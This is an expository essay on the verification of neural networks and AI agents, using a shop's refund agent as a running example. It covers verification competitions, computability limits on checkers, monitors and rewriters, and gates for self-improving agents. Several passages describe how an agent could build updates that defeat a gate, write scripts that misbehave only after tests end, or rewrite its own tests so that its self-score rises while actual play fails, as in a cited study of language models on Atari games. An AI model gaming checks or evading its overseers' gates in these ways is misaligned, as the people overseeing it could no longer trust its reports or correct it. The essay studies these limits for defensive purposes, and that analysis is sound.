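The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGGNet-16 is by far the largest in the table, but in some of its problems only one pixel can vary, and such a small input region leaves most ReLUs with a fixed sign. Another set, Relusplitter, uses networks rewritten so that more ReLUs can change sign, which makes the problems harder even though the networks compute the same functions as before.

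The percentages also depend on the choice of problems. The CIFAR-100 set excludes images on which a simple bounding method already succeeded, so a verifier would do better on ordinary images than the table suggests.

Most of the image problems concern local robustness. The verifier takes one photograph and checks whether slight changes to any or all of its pixels can change the label. A proof covers infinitely many pictures, but they all look almost the same as the original. If the shop's owner had such a proof for a photograph of a cracked television, it would cover that photograph with a little noise, but not the next customer's photograph, taken in another room from another angle. The ACAS Xu properties are broader because five physical quantities are enough to describe a whole class of encounters.

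The competition checks a "proved" answer less strictly than a reported violation. A tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it to check. A tool that claims the property holds needs no certificate, and its answer counts as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues name certificates for "proved" answers as a longer-term goal.

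Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track, and the organisers marked none of its answers as incorrect. It reported that the property holds for 1,947 of those problems, and anyone relying on these results has to trust AI-written code.

Rounding can also undermine a proof, because most verification methods reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds after every operation. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors in their own calculations but say this doesn't guarantee soundness. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues had to specify the software version and processor used to check counterexamples, because an input very close to the limit may violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

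### What another round of training does to the proof

Suppose the shop retrains its small refund network on this year's claims, and the coefficient of the second ReLU moves from $-1$ to $-0.7$:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5).$$

For a completely cracked screen, $x = 1$, this gives $1 - 0.35 = 0.65$. The suggested refund is now 65%, so the theorem is false. The new network may even score better than the old one on the shop's test cases, if few of them involve completely cracked screens.

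A guarantee that holds for any weights, such as a payment limit enforced outside the network, would still have held after the update. A theorem about particular weights needs to be rechecked after each update, although a small enough change can't break it here, because the old proof established 0.5 when only 0.6 was needed. With the coefficient $-w$, the output at $x = 1$ is $1 - 0.5w$, which stays within 0.6 as long as $w \ge 0.8$.

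Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, turn this margin into a general bound on changes to the final layer's coefficients. For a property that limits a single output, the bound is the margin divided by the greatest length of the vector of signals entering that layer. In our example the margin is 0.1, and the signals are the outputs of the two ReLUs. They are largest at $x = 1$, where they are 1 and 0.5, so the vector's greatest length is $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12$. The owner can therefore accept any change to the two final coefficients whose length as a vector is at most $0.1 / 1.12 \approx 0.09$. This is stricter than the limit of 0.2 for the second coefficient alone because it also covers changes to both coefficients that push the output up together.

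Larger changes require a new verification, but it can reuse part of the old proof. A branch-and-bound proof is a tree of cases, where each split depends on whether the input to a particular ReLU is negative. The two cases cover every possibility whatever the weights are, so a verifier can keep the tree and recompute only the bounds in its final cases. In the retrained refund network, the case where the second ReLU is off still gives $y = x \le 0.5$. The other case now gives $y = 0.3x + 0.35$, which reaches 0.65 at $x = 1$, so the verifier immediately finds the counterexample.

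IVAN, the tool that Ugare and colleagues built, also prunes splits that did little to tighten the bounds the first time. In their small worked example, verifying the updated network from scratch takes nine bound computations, reusing the old tree takes five, and reusing the pruned tree takes three.

The tests used networks whose weights had been rounded to 16 or 8 bits, a common way to make a network smaller and faster. On average, the tool was 2.4 times as fast as verifying from scratch on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on ACAS Xu. In the best case it cut the time from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. It did not speed up easy problems, which took little time anyway.

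IVAN's speed advantage shrinks as the network changes more. When Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight by 2%, IVAN was between 1.3 and 2 times as fast as starting afresh. At 10%, it was slower on four of the five networks because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. Re-verifying a retrained network is harder than rechecking a rule base after adding a rule, which leaves the old rules unchanged. A round of training usually changes weights in many layers, so a verifier has to recompute nearly everything except the list of cases.

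### Transformers

Language models use a different kind of network, the transformer. Its main component is attention, which lets each position in a text draw on information from other positions, in amounts calculated from the text. Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and it uses curved functions. A ReLU becomes exactly linear after one split, but straight lines enclosing a curve always leave some slack.

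The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Their designers deliberately kept them this small and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. The task is to determine whether changing each colour value in a small image by up to 1/255 can alter its label. After the designers removed the easiest problems and those for which they could find a counterexample, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 properties.

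Another tool, ACT, claimed to prove all 200. A false claim could easily go unnoticed, since nobody has a counterexample to any of these properties. ACT also gave ten answers on other problem sets that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The figure of 123 is more reliable, though no certificates support it either.

Verifiers do better on transformers with few inputs. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 problems on image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some of them built with transformers. But these generators take only five numbers as input, while a language model takes a whole text.

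Allowing texts of unlimited length can make verification impossible in general, not just slow. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) studies encoders, here transformers that read a text and output "yes" or "no", and the problem of deciding whether any text would make a given encoder output "yes". This problem is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, which have unlimited precision. That means no procedure can solve it correctly for every such encoder. With numbers of fixed width it becomes decidable, but some versions are provably harder than the NP-complete problem for ReLU networks.

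Limiting the length makes the question trivially decidable, because there are finitely many texts to try. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about $10^{4699}$ texts of 1,000 tokens.

A prover who knows how the network works could do much better. In 2024, Gross and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's weights carry out its task, to write what they call compact proofs. Their small transformers had learned to output the largest number in a short list. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, and running the network on each one proves its exact accuracy. A shorter proof can use the network's mechanism, which is to pay most attention to the largest number and then copy it. The prover checks how much more attention the network pays to the larger of two numbers, and how reliably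 it copies each number. This takes far fewer steps than running every list, and it guarantees a minimum accuracy.

The proven minimum is lower than the true accuracy because the explanation never accounts for everything the weights do. The prover has to assume the worst about whatever is left unexplained, and these worst-case errors add up. Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds, and that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. They say a main obstacle is that unexplained errors accumulate. The problem would presumably be worse in a large language model, whose mechanisms are mostly unknown and whose tasks are much harder to state than finding the largest number.

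### When the model writes at length

The networks discussed so far calculate their answers in a single pass. A language model that reasons before answering runs its network once for every token it writes, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass. A formula for 1,000 tokens of reasoning therefore contains 1,000 linked copies of the network, and if one pass involves a million units, the formula has to represent a billion.

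The links between passes are also harder to handle than the layers inside a network. A small uncertainty in the input stays a range of numbers from layer to layer, but between passes the model has to choose one token, and a small change in the numbers may change that choice from "approve" to "refuse". The two resulting texts can then differ completely, so no narrow range contains both. If only two tokens were possible at every step, there would be $2^{1000}$ possible texts after 1,000 steps.

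Many models also choose each token at random, using probabilities that the network calculates. The standard formula for these probabilities never gives exactly zero. Unless the surrounding program blocks unlikely tokens, the model could therefore write any sentence that fits within its length limit, and no proof can rule one out. The owner could instead ask for proof that the probability is small. If the chance of a forbidden token were proved to be at most one in a million at each step, whatever the model had written so far, the total chance over 10,000 steps would be at most 1%. This is difficult to prove because the proof must again cover an enormous number of possible texts.

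Without a limit on length, the question becomes one about programs in general. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* excludes transformers that combine an encoder with a decoder, the part that generates text, because they are so expressive that almost all such questions about them are easily shown to be undecidable.

### Why "do no harm" is not a region

Even with unlimited computing time, a verifier would need a precise statement of which inputs and outputs the theorem covers. "At most 60% of the price" is a condition on one output number, but "do no harm" doesn't specify a set of inputs or outputs. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent how to open the back of a television. The same instructions would be useful to a repairer and could be deadly to someone who doesn't know that parts of an old set can hold a charge after it is unplugged. The harm depends on who reads the reply and what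 they do next, which are not part of the network's output.

The sentence classifiers in the competition illustrate what can be verified when the property is narrower. Ladner and colleagues describe two small networks, one that recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot and one that deals with medical questions to a chatbot. A language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The designers then vary a sentence without changing its meaning, by adding typing errors or rewording it, and find the smallest box in the 30-dimensional space that contains all the variations. The theorem to prove is that the classifier gives every point in the box the same correct label.

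Of the 1,080 boxes, 418 passed and 662 failed. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that some sentence would fool the classifier, since the point the verifier found may not correspond to any sentence. A pass covers only the wordings that fall inside the box, and a new wording of the same question may fall outside it. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the 30 numbers, so that model belongs to the trusted base. The property concerns only the label, and whether the chatbot then gives a truthful answer depends on a different and much larger network.

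## Where does verification before execution stop working in principle?

With enough time, a verifier can settle any of the properties of ReLU networks discussed above. But a program with a loop may run forever, so no amount of time is sure to be enough to verify it. The shop's owner faces this problem once the refund agent writes scripts for its own use, such as one that processes a backlog of claims. She wants a checker that reads each script before it runs and determines whether it could ever pay more than 500 dollars without a recorded approval.

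In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a program $D$ could solve it. We could then write a program $G$ that takes the text of any program and uses $D$ to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If $D$'s answer is "stops", $G$ runs forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", $G$ stops. When $G$ is given its own text, $D$'s answer about $G$ is therefore wrong, so $D$ can't exist.

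### A puzzle followed by a forbidden act

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, prove that no checker can decide for every program whether it will harm people. They construct a program that first runs another program, $T$, in isolation and then carries out a harmful act, so it does harm exactly when $T$ stops. A checker that judged all such programs correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

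The argument holds even when harm is precisely defined. For example, the refund agent's script could search for a solution to a puzzle in its first stage and, if it finds one, make an unapproved payment of 800 dollars in its second. The script is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution.

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends this to every semantic property that some programs have and others lack. No checker can decide such a property correctly for all programs. To see why, suppose that a program that runs forever without doing anything visible has the property. (If it lacks the property, the same argument works with the roles reversed.) Take a program $q$ that lacks the property, and write a new program that silently works on a puzzle and behaves like $q$ if it finds a solution. The new program lacks the property exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

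The proof requires that two programs with the same visible behaviour either both have the property or both lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues leave out this condition and state the theorem for any non-trivial property. That is too broad, because a checker can decide whether a script contains fewer than a million instructions just by counting them.

### What a finite record can settle

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always gives the right verdict, but it leaves open whether one of the two verdicts could be reliable. Pérez-Acle examines this for safety, response and confidentiality. His preprint has not been peer reviewed, though much of it rests on classical theorems and the main proofs are short.

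He calls a set of programs confirmable if some procedure eventually says "yes" to every program in the set and never says "yes" to any other. On a program outside the set, the procedure may run forever. If every program in the set has a certificate, such a procedure exists, since it can try all possible certificates one after another. What Pérez-Acle calls a rulebook is a finite set of rules that backs each verdict with a certificate. A rulebook can therefore describe a set exactly only if the set is confirmable. His results are:

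| Requirement | Are the violating programs confirmable? | Are the compliant programs confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality | No | No |
| Response | No | No |

Running a program until it performs a forbidden act confirms that it is unsafe, but no procedure can confirm every safe program. A program can be written to search for a solution to a puzzle and perform the forbidden act only if it finds one, so it is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A procedure that confirmed every safe program would therefore identify every unsolvable puzzle. Running it alongside a search for solutions would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

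Response (every customer eventually gets a decision) can't be confirmed in general either. Suppose a script handles claim number $n$ by first working on a puzzle for $n$ steps. It hangs if it finds a solution in that time and otherwise decides the claim. If the puzzle has no solution, every customer gets a decision, but confirming this would again mean confirming that a puzzle is unsolvable. Violations of response can't be confirmed in general, as a second script shows. It works on the puzzle until it finds a solution and only then starts deciding claims, so it leaves customers waiting forever exactly when no solution exists.

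Some leaks of the hidden fraud flag are easy to confirm. If the first letter to a flagged customer differs from the first letter to an unflagged one, two short runs prove the leak. But suppose a script writes to unflagged customers at once and sends flagged customers the same letter only after solving a puzzle. Pérez-Acle's definition of confidentiality ignores timing, so the script complies if the letter ever arrives, and no log can prove that it never will. Compliance can't be confirmed either, because a different script might reveal the flag only after solving the puzzle.

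All of these failures follow from a general theorem about what can be confirmed from a record, meaning a finite list of visible events on finitely many inputs. Pérez-Acle proves that a set of programs defined by their visible behaviour is confirmable exactly when a procedure can list records such that a program belongs to the set if and only if its behaviour includes at least one of the listed records. This adapts the Rice–Shapiro theorem, a classical refinement of Rice's theorem, to actions and published values.

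Adding behavior to a program therefore can't remove it from a confirmable set. A program that never does anything visible is safe, but one that does nothing for a year and then makes an unapproved payment is not, so the set of safe programs isn't confirmable. The set of scripts that violate the letter requirement isn't confirmable for the same reason, since sending the missing letter makes a violating script compliant. The set of programs that comply with the response requirement isn't confirmable for a different reason, because no finite record can include a decision for every possible customer.

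Pérez-Acle draws practical advice from this. A requirement such as "publishes a signed statement before acting" can be confirmed on a given input, because a short record establishes it and nothing the program does later can undo it. Requirements with "never" or "always eventually" can't be confirmed this way. The owner still needs some of them, because a signed statement at the start of a script doesn't prevent an unapproved payment at the end.

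He also gives an example of a safe-looking script that nobody can currently certify. It checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs the forbidden act if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Computers have found no exception below $4 \times 10^{18}$, but nobody has proved the conjecture, and certifying the script would amount to proving it.

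When Pérez-Acle tested the Goldbach script for up to a million steps, it did nothing forbidden. For comparison, he wrote a similar script based on the false claim that every square is below one million, and the test caught it at step 1,001. A longer test of the Goldbach script would give the same result unless the conjecture is false.

### Blocking and rewriting

These limits apply to judging a program, but preventing a violation can be easier. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, a peer-reviewed 2006 paper by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, compared three ways to enforce a security policy on untrusted programs: static analysis, monitors that can intervene, and rewriters, which change a program before it runs.

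A static analysis can enforce a policy exactly if and only if some procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program satisfies it. Hamlen and colleagues give "terminates within 100 steps" as an example. In 100 steps a program can read at most 100 symbols of input, so the analysis can simulate it on every input of that length. No procedure can decide "eventually terminates" for every program. A static analysis can still guarantee eventual termination by accepting only programs that terminate within 100 steps, but then it rejects every program that terminates later.

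A monitor can enforce some policies that no static analysis can decide. One example is a policy that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads first when it starts. The monitor checks each step before it runs and stops the program just before a forbidden write, so it doesn't have to predict the whole run. The shop could use a monitor to block every payment above 500 dollars that lacks a recorded approval. But a monitor can't force a program to finish its work, and blocking a payment halfway through a backlog may leave the shop's records inconsistent.

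A rewriter can also enforce a form of confidentiality. Hamlen and colleagues describe a directory with a secret file whose existence must not influence an untrusted program. No monitor can enforce this policy, since it depends on comparing the program's behaviour with and without the file. A rewriter can change the program so that directory listings omit the file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and any other program no longer has anything to react to, so there is no need to determine which kind it was. The shop could do the same by removing the fraud flag from the data that the agent's scripts can read.

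### The programs a rulebook leaves out

If the owner wants to judge scripts in advance, even a long rulebook may not cover all the safe ones that matter. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook misses. The program, $q$, contains a copy of the rulebook's certificate checker and searches for a certificate that $q$ itself is safe. If it finds one, it performs the forbidden act.

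A sound rulebook can't contain such a certificate, because $q$ would then be unsafe. The search therefore never ends and $q$ never does anything forbidden, so $q$ is a safe program without a certificate. The construction relies on Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a program obtain and use its own code.

If the certificate checker's code is $n$ bits long, $q$ is $n$ bits long plus a constant for the search and the self-reference. Pérez-Acle built $q$ for four simple sound checkers of between 64 and 409 characters. The search and the self-reference added 938 to 949 characters, so "about $n$ bits" is accurate only for checkers much longer than these. None of the four checkers certified its $q$, and none of the four programs did anything forbidden in 100,000 steps.

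Adding $q$ to the rulebook by hand fixes only that omission, since the extended rulebook misses a new program built in the same way. There are infinitely many omitted programs. Someone who already knows that the rulebook is sound can see that $q$ is safe, but the rulebook can't certify $q$ on that basis without becoming unsound. This difficulty is related to the theorems of Gödel and Löb about systems that reason about themselves.

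Pérez-Acle proves similar results for confidentiality and response, but one of his constructions needs a correction. To show that a rulebook fails to certify some program that answers every request, he has the program search for a certificate and answer if there is none. If there is none, an unlimited search never ends, so the program never answers. The argument works if the program tries only the first $n$ possible certificates on request number $n$. If a certificate existed, the program would find it on all sufficiently late requests and could hang on them. A sound rulebook therefore contains no such certificate, so the program always answers.

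*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026), another unreviewed preprint, also claims that certification fails beyond a certain size. The complexity $K(x)$ of a piece of data $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so it is high for a long string of random digits and low for a million zeros. Here $x$ records an input, the system's output and the policy that the output should satisfy.

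Hasan's theorem is that a sound proof system can't prove any statement of the form "$x$ complies with the policy, and $K(x) > n$" once $n$ is large enough. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found a proof of such a statement and then print $x$. That program needs a fixed amount of code plus about $\log n$ bits to specify $n$. For large $n$ the total is less than $n$ bits, which contradicts $K(x) > n$.

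The proof is essentially Gregory Chaitin's from 1974, and it rules out proving that $x$ is complex. Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given level of complexity doesn't follow from this. For example, a list of a million payments whose amounts look random but are all below 500 dollars is highly complex, yet a program can certify that it complies with a 500-dollar limit by reading it once.

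Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each case, but the limit he claims would still apply, since a fixed procedure has to check those proofs too. Pérez-Acle's result is more relevant to the refund agent because it concerns what a program will do, which a checker can't determine just by inspecting the program.

### Real computers are finite

One objection is that no real computer has unlimited memory. A program that uses at most $m$ bits of memory, including its position in the code, can be in at most $2^m$ different states. If it hasn't performed the forbidden act after $2^m$ steps, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. A checker can therefore decide whether the program is safe by running it for $2^m$ steps.

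But even with 100 bits, enough to store about 12 letters, $2^m$ is roughly $10^{30}$. At a billion steps per second, the check would take 40 trillion years. The objection would be stronger if a checker could get the same answer much faster by analysing the code.

Pérez-Acle proves that it can't always do so. Suppose the requirement is that a program must not perform the forbidden act within its first $T$ steps. A checker can decide this by running the program for $T$ steps. For any given checker, there is also a program $d_T$ that runs the checker on $d_T$'s own code and does the opposite of what the verdict predicts:

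- If the verdict is "permitted", $d_T$ performs the forbidden act.
- If the verdict is "forbidden", $d_T$ stops without doing anything.

A verdict that arrives early enough for $d_T$ to act on it within its $T$ steps is wrong in both cases. A checker that is always right must therefore take about $T$ steps on $d_T$, up to a constant factor because running one program inside another slows it down. The proof adapts a classical argument that computers can solve more problems given more time. Raising $T$ from a thousand to a million adds only about ten bits to the length of $d_T$, so the checker can't avoid this work by limiting scripts to a modest length.

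To demonstrate the theorem, Pérez-Acle wrote eight checkers and generated a program of this kind against each one at each of eight time budgets, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program for the whole budget was right every time, while the other seven were wrong every time, including one that ran the program for half the budget and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

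He then sets $T = 2^m$ to answer the objection about finite machines. This step proves slightly less than it appears to, because $d_T$ has to run the checker and may need more than $m$ bits of memory to do it. For programs that do fit in $m$ bits, he establishes a limit on memory. A checker that is always right about them needs roughly $m$ bits, because otherwise a program that fits in $m$ bits could run the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts. Whether every such checker also needs exponentially many steps is an open question in complexity theory.

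In practice the shop would probably stop any script that runs for more than an hour. The theorem then implies that, in the worst case, a check that is always right can't take much less time than running the script for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't move real money. A much faster check has to be wrong about some scripts or leave them undecided.

### How far the limits reach

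Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee the containment of a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any human. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, argues that this doesn't follow, because engineers can prove things about a particular program even though no checker works for all programs. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

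Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, because the problems we would want it to solve are too hard for restricted languages. CSER replies that an AI system could be designed not to run arbitrary programs, even if it is more capable than people at every task they routinely face. The theorem doesn't rule this out. But such a design has to restrict the code the system may run, and an agent that writes ordinary Python for itself has no such restriction.

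*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys theorems of this type and concludes that they rule out 100% guarantees of security. That conclusion is too strong if it covers individual systems, since the seL4 kernel has a proof. The theorems rule out a checker that is always right about programs in a general-purpose language.

The limits can disappear when the language is restricted, as with plain Datalog and ReLU networks, but requiring every script to stop is not enough. Suppose a script stops promptly on every claim, and pays claim number $n$ without approval exactly when a certain puzzle has a solution that takes at most $n$ steps to find. This script is safe only if the puzzle has no solution. The owner would also have to limit the number of possible claims, or restrict the scripts enough that a checker can reason about all claims at once.

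A checker that flips coins has no advantage over one that doesn't. Pérez-Acle shows that if a coin-flipping checker gave the right answer with probability at least two thirds on every program, an ordinary checker could calculate the probability of each answer closely enough to find the right one with certainty.

The theorems are about the worst case, and ordinary programs may be much easier to judge. To measure this, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. He excluded the few whose behaviour his methods couldn't determine. Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe, and most of those performed the forbidden act within a few steps.

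He then measured how often short test runs missed unsafe programs. Among 24-instruction programs, 8-step tests missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, 16-step tests missed 2.9%, and 32-step tests missed 0.2%. Across all program lengths, 64-step tests missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

The confidentiality test gave a different result. It compared what a program had published for each value of the secret by the time the test ended. It wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length, and this share didn't fall when the test grew from 64 steps to 4,096. Each of the 5,434 compliant programs that failed the longest test published the same endless sequence for both values of the secret, but at different speeds, so wherever the test stopped, the program had published more for one value than for the other.

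These figures are weak evidence about scripts written by an AI agent, which are longer than 24 instructions and far from random. They do suggest that hard cases rarely arise by chance. The refund agent might produce them if it were trying to get past the checker. It might also produce them without that aim if training rewarded it for scripts that pass, because scripts that misbehave only after the test ends would pass too.

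### A list that is good enough

The shop doesn't need a verdict on every possible script. Let $P$ be the set of all safe scripts and $O$ the set of scripts that the shop is obliged to run, for instance because its refund process depends on them. The checker has to accept some set $A$ with

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

It then accepts every script that the shop must run and no unsafe one. What happens to the other safe scripts doesn't matter. By Pérez-Acle's admission theorem, a checker that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set $A$ fits between $O$ and $P$. If the checker may never reach a verdict on some scripts, a confirmable set between $O$ and $P$ is enough.

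The theorem holds because the set of scripts that a successful checker accepts is such an $A$, and conversely, a procedure that decides or confirms $A$ can serve as the checker. If the shop must run every safe script, so that $O = P$, no checker can succeed, because $A$ would have to equal $P$. Hamlen and colleagues had already shown this special case for static analysis.

For the refund agent, $A$ could consist of scripts that go through a fixed list of claims once and can pay only by calling a function that looks up the approval. A checker can determine from the text whether a script has this form. Someone has to verify the payment function, but only once. The Linux kernel has a checker of this kind for small extension programs. It admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects some that are harmless.

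A simple list of permitted machines may exclude many that meet the requirement. Pérez-Acle examined every machine of a certain type with three, four or five states, which are small enough to classify exactly. The simplest list for safety contains only machines without the forbidden operation. It included 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. For confidentiality, a list of machines that never publish anything included 35.3% of the compliant machines with three states and 10.9% of those with five.

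The theorem doesn't show how to find a suitable list, and for some obligations none exists. Suppose the shop let partner firms submit scripts and promised to run every safe one. Any checker that accepted all of the partners' safe scripts would also accept some unsafe ones, even if the shop could still reject anything its own agent wrote.

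## What changes when the system rewrites itself?

Each of the refund agent's scripts did one job and then ended. Suppose the agent also proposes new versions of itself, and each version the shop accepts proposes the next. A mistake by the checker can now have lasting effects, because a bad version that passes stays in place and proposes its own successors.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, describe this loop with four parts:

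- the current agent, a program $p$;
- a proposed update, another program $q$;
- a gate $V$, which always finishes and either accepts or rejects the change from $p$ to $q$;
- a true score $J$, which measures how good a program really is and which may be impossible to compute.

The update is an improvement if $J(q) > J(p)$. In practice the gate might be a set of tests, an automated reviewer, or a reward model, which is a neural network trained to rate outputs. A sound gate accepts only improvements, and a complete gate accepts all of them.

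### An update that does the opposite

No gate is both sound and complete, even for a very simple score. Take one claim that the shop ought to pay, and let $J$ be 1 for a program that eventually pays it and 0 for any other program. The current agent refuses the claim, so $J(p) = 0$. Now consider an update $q$ that handles the claim as follows:

1. It runs the gate on the change from $p$ to $q$.
2. If the gate accepts, it refuses the claim.
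3. If the gate rejects, it pays the claim.

If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ scores 0 and is no improvement, but if the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ scores 1 and is a real improvement. The update always reaches its second or third step because the gate always finishes. The update can refer to its own code by Kleene's recursion theorem, as Pérez-Acle's programs did.

The proof requires only that the score depends on what a program does, not how it is written, and that at least one possible behaviour scores higher than another. It therefore also applies to the agent's success rate over a year or the shop's expected profit.

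Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly restates Rice's theorem, because "better than $p$" is a semantic property once $p$ is fixed. Their proof also constructs the update on which a given gate fails.

The owner could use a searcher to find just one improvement among the agent's proposals, if there is any, rather than judge every proposal. Moser and colleagues prove that no searcher that always finishes can do this for every program that generates proposals without sometimes returning one that is not an improvement, even if the searcher can read the program's code.

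The construction uses a generator whose first proposal is a program $q$ and whose other proposals are all copies of the current agent. When $q$ receives the claim, it runs the searcher on this same generator, then refuses the claim if the searcher picks $q$ and pays it otherwise. Picking $q$ is therefore a mistake. If the searcher doesn't pick $q$, then $q$ is an improvement and the searcher should have returned something, but the only other program available is the current agent.

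Finding an improvement is closer to deciding whether a program is one than Moser and colleagues suggest when they say that this result goes beyond Rice's theorem, which concerns only deciding. If a generator proposes the same program $q$ every time, a correct searcher would return $q$ if it is an improvement and nothing if it isn't, and so would decide whether $q$ is an improvement. The longer proof adds an explanation of how the source of the proposals can itself make the search fail.

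### Coin flips and hidden gates

A randomized gate that errs with probability at most one third on every update does no better, because an ordinary program could replace it, as Pérez-Acle showed for checkers.

Hiding the gate's code from the agent helps more, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because an update on which the gate fails still exists. An agent that doesn't know the code can't construct that update deliberately, though it may learn to predict the gate's decisions from the record of accepted and rejected updates. Some hard cases also require no knowledge of the gate. For example, an update that makes the system solve a puzzle before paying the claim is an improvement exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and no gate can determine that for every puzzle.

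A gate with a memory of earlier proposals has the same weakness, because for each state of its memory there is an update on which it fails. The theorems do not cover gates that use human input, since the model includes only automatic procedures.

### What a time limit makes possible

The guarantees hold again if the owner accepts a bounded score. Let $J_T(p)$ be 1 if $p$ pays the claim within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. She also limits the search to the first $B$ proposals and gives the generator a fixed time to produce each one. A searcher can then run the current agent and every proposal for $T$ steps and return the first proposal that scores higher. The search always finishes, and any program it returns improves the bounded score. If the generator meets its deadlines and at least one of the $B$ proposals scores higher than the current agent, the searcher finds one.

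An update that does the opposite of what the searcher predicts no longer works. The update would have to run the searcher to find out what it will select, but the searcher takes more than $T$ steps because it runs the proposals for that long. The update would miss its deadline and score 0. This fits the earlier result that a checker that is always right about a program's first $T$ steps needs about $T$ steps in the worst case, since the exhaustive searcher takes at least that long.

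Moser and colleagues extend the result to agents that respond to an environment, which could include a customer who writes back. They assume a fixed number of rounds, finitely many possible actions and replies, a limit on computing time per action, and probabilities and rewards that are all fractions. These assumptions make the score a finite sum over every possible conversation. Ten possible replies in each of twelve rounds can produce $10^{12}$ conversations for each proposal, so a computable score can still take far too long to calculate.

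### Six tasks and three updates

Even an exhaustive gate guarantees only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that a gate of this kind accepts one after another while the agent keeps getting worse. With six tasks and three updates, it goes as follows:

| Version | Right and in time | Right but too late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
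| $p_0$ | none | tasks 1–6 | none | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | task 1 | tasks 2–5 | task 6 | 1 | 5 |
| $p_2$ | tasks 1–2 | tasks 3–4 | tasks 5–6 | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | tasks 1–3 | none | tasks 4–6 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one slow correct answer fast and replaces another slow correct answer with a wrong one. The bounded score gives 0 to both late answers and wrong answers, so the gate detects the gain but not the loss.

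A well-meaning engineer who wanted a faster agent might write all four programs, none of which contains the gate's code or reacts to its verdicts. Suppose the refund agent looks up old orders before it decides, and this takes longer than the tests allow. If an update replaces the lookup with a quick guess, the agent gets some claims right within the time limit, which raises its test score. It also gets other claims wrong, and the tests can't detect those errors.

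The damage is limited because the true score counts every right answer, while the bounded score counts only those that are also in time, so the true score can never be lower than the bounded one. After three accepted updates, the agent must still get at least three tasks right. In the general version of the example, with $2k$ tasks and $k$ updates, the true score falls from $2k$ to $k$, where it equals the bounded score.

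Moser and colleagues recommend keeping the short time limit for routine rounds and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. A long enough limit would raise $p_1$'s score from 1 to 5 and show how many correct answers the routine test misses. But $p_3$ scores 3 under either limit, so re-evaluating it alone would not show that the agent has lost correct answers. The owner would discover this only by also running a stored copy of $p_0$ under the longer limit and finding that it scores 6, so she has to keep old versions. Even then, the agent could lose answers that take longer than the new limit without her noticing. How fast the true score can fall when the agent adapts to the schedule of re-evaluations is an open question.

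### When the agent writes its own tests

In that example, the true score can't fall below the bounded score because both use the same six tasks. An agent that can rewrite its tests has no such guarantee, because its score can rise when the tests get easier. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the two scores can differ in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*.

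The experiment used seven language models and five Atari games. In each run, a model started with a weak program for playing the game and a set of tests for that program, and revised both over ten rounds. The self-score, between 0 and 1, came from the model's own tests. In the hidden evaluation, the final program played complete games under changed conditions, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous move.

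All 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the final programs played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5 ended with a perfect self-score in all five games, but its Pong program lost every point and its Seaquest program scored zero. The changed conditions, which the models couldn't observe, may explain some of the gap between self-scores and actual play, but they hardly explain the Pong result.

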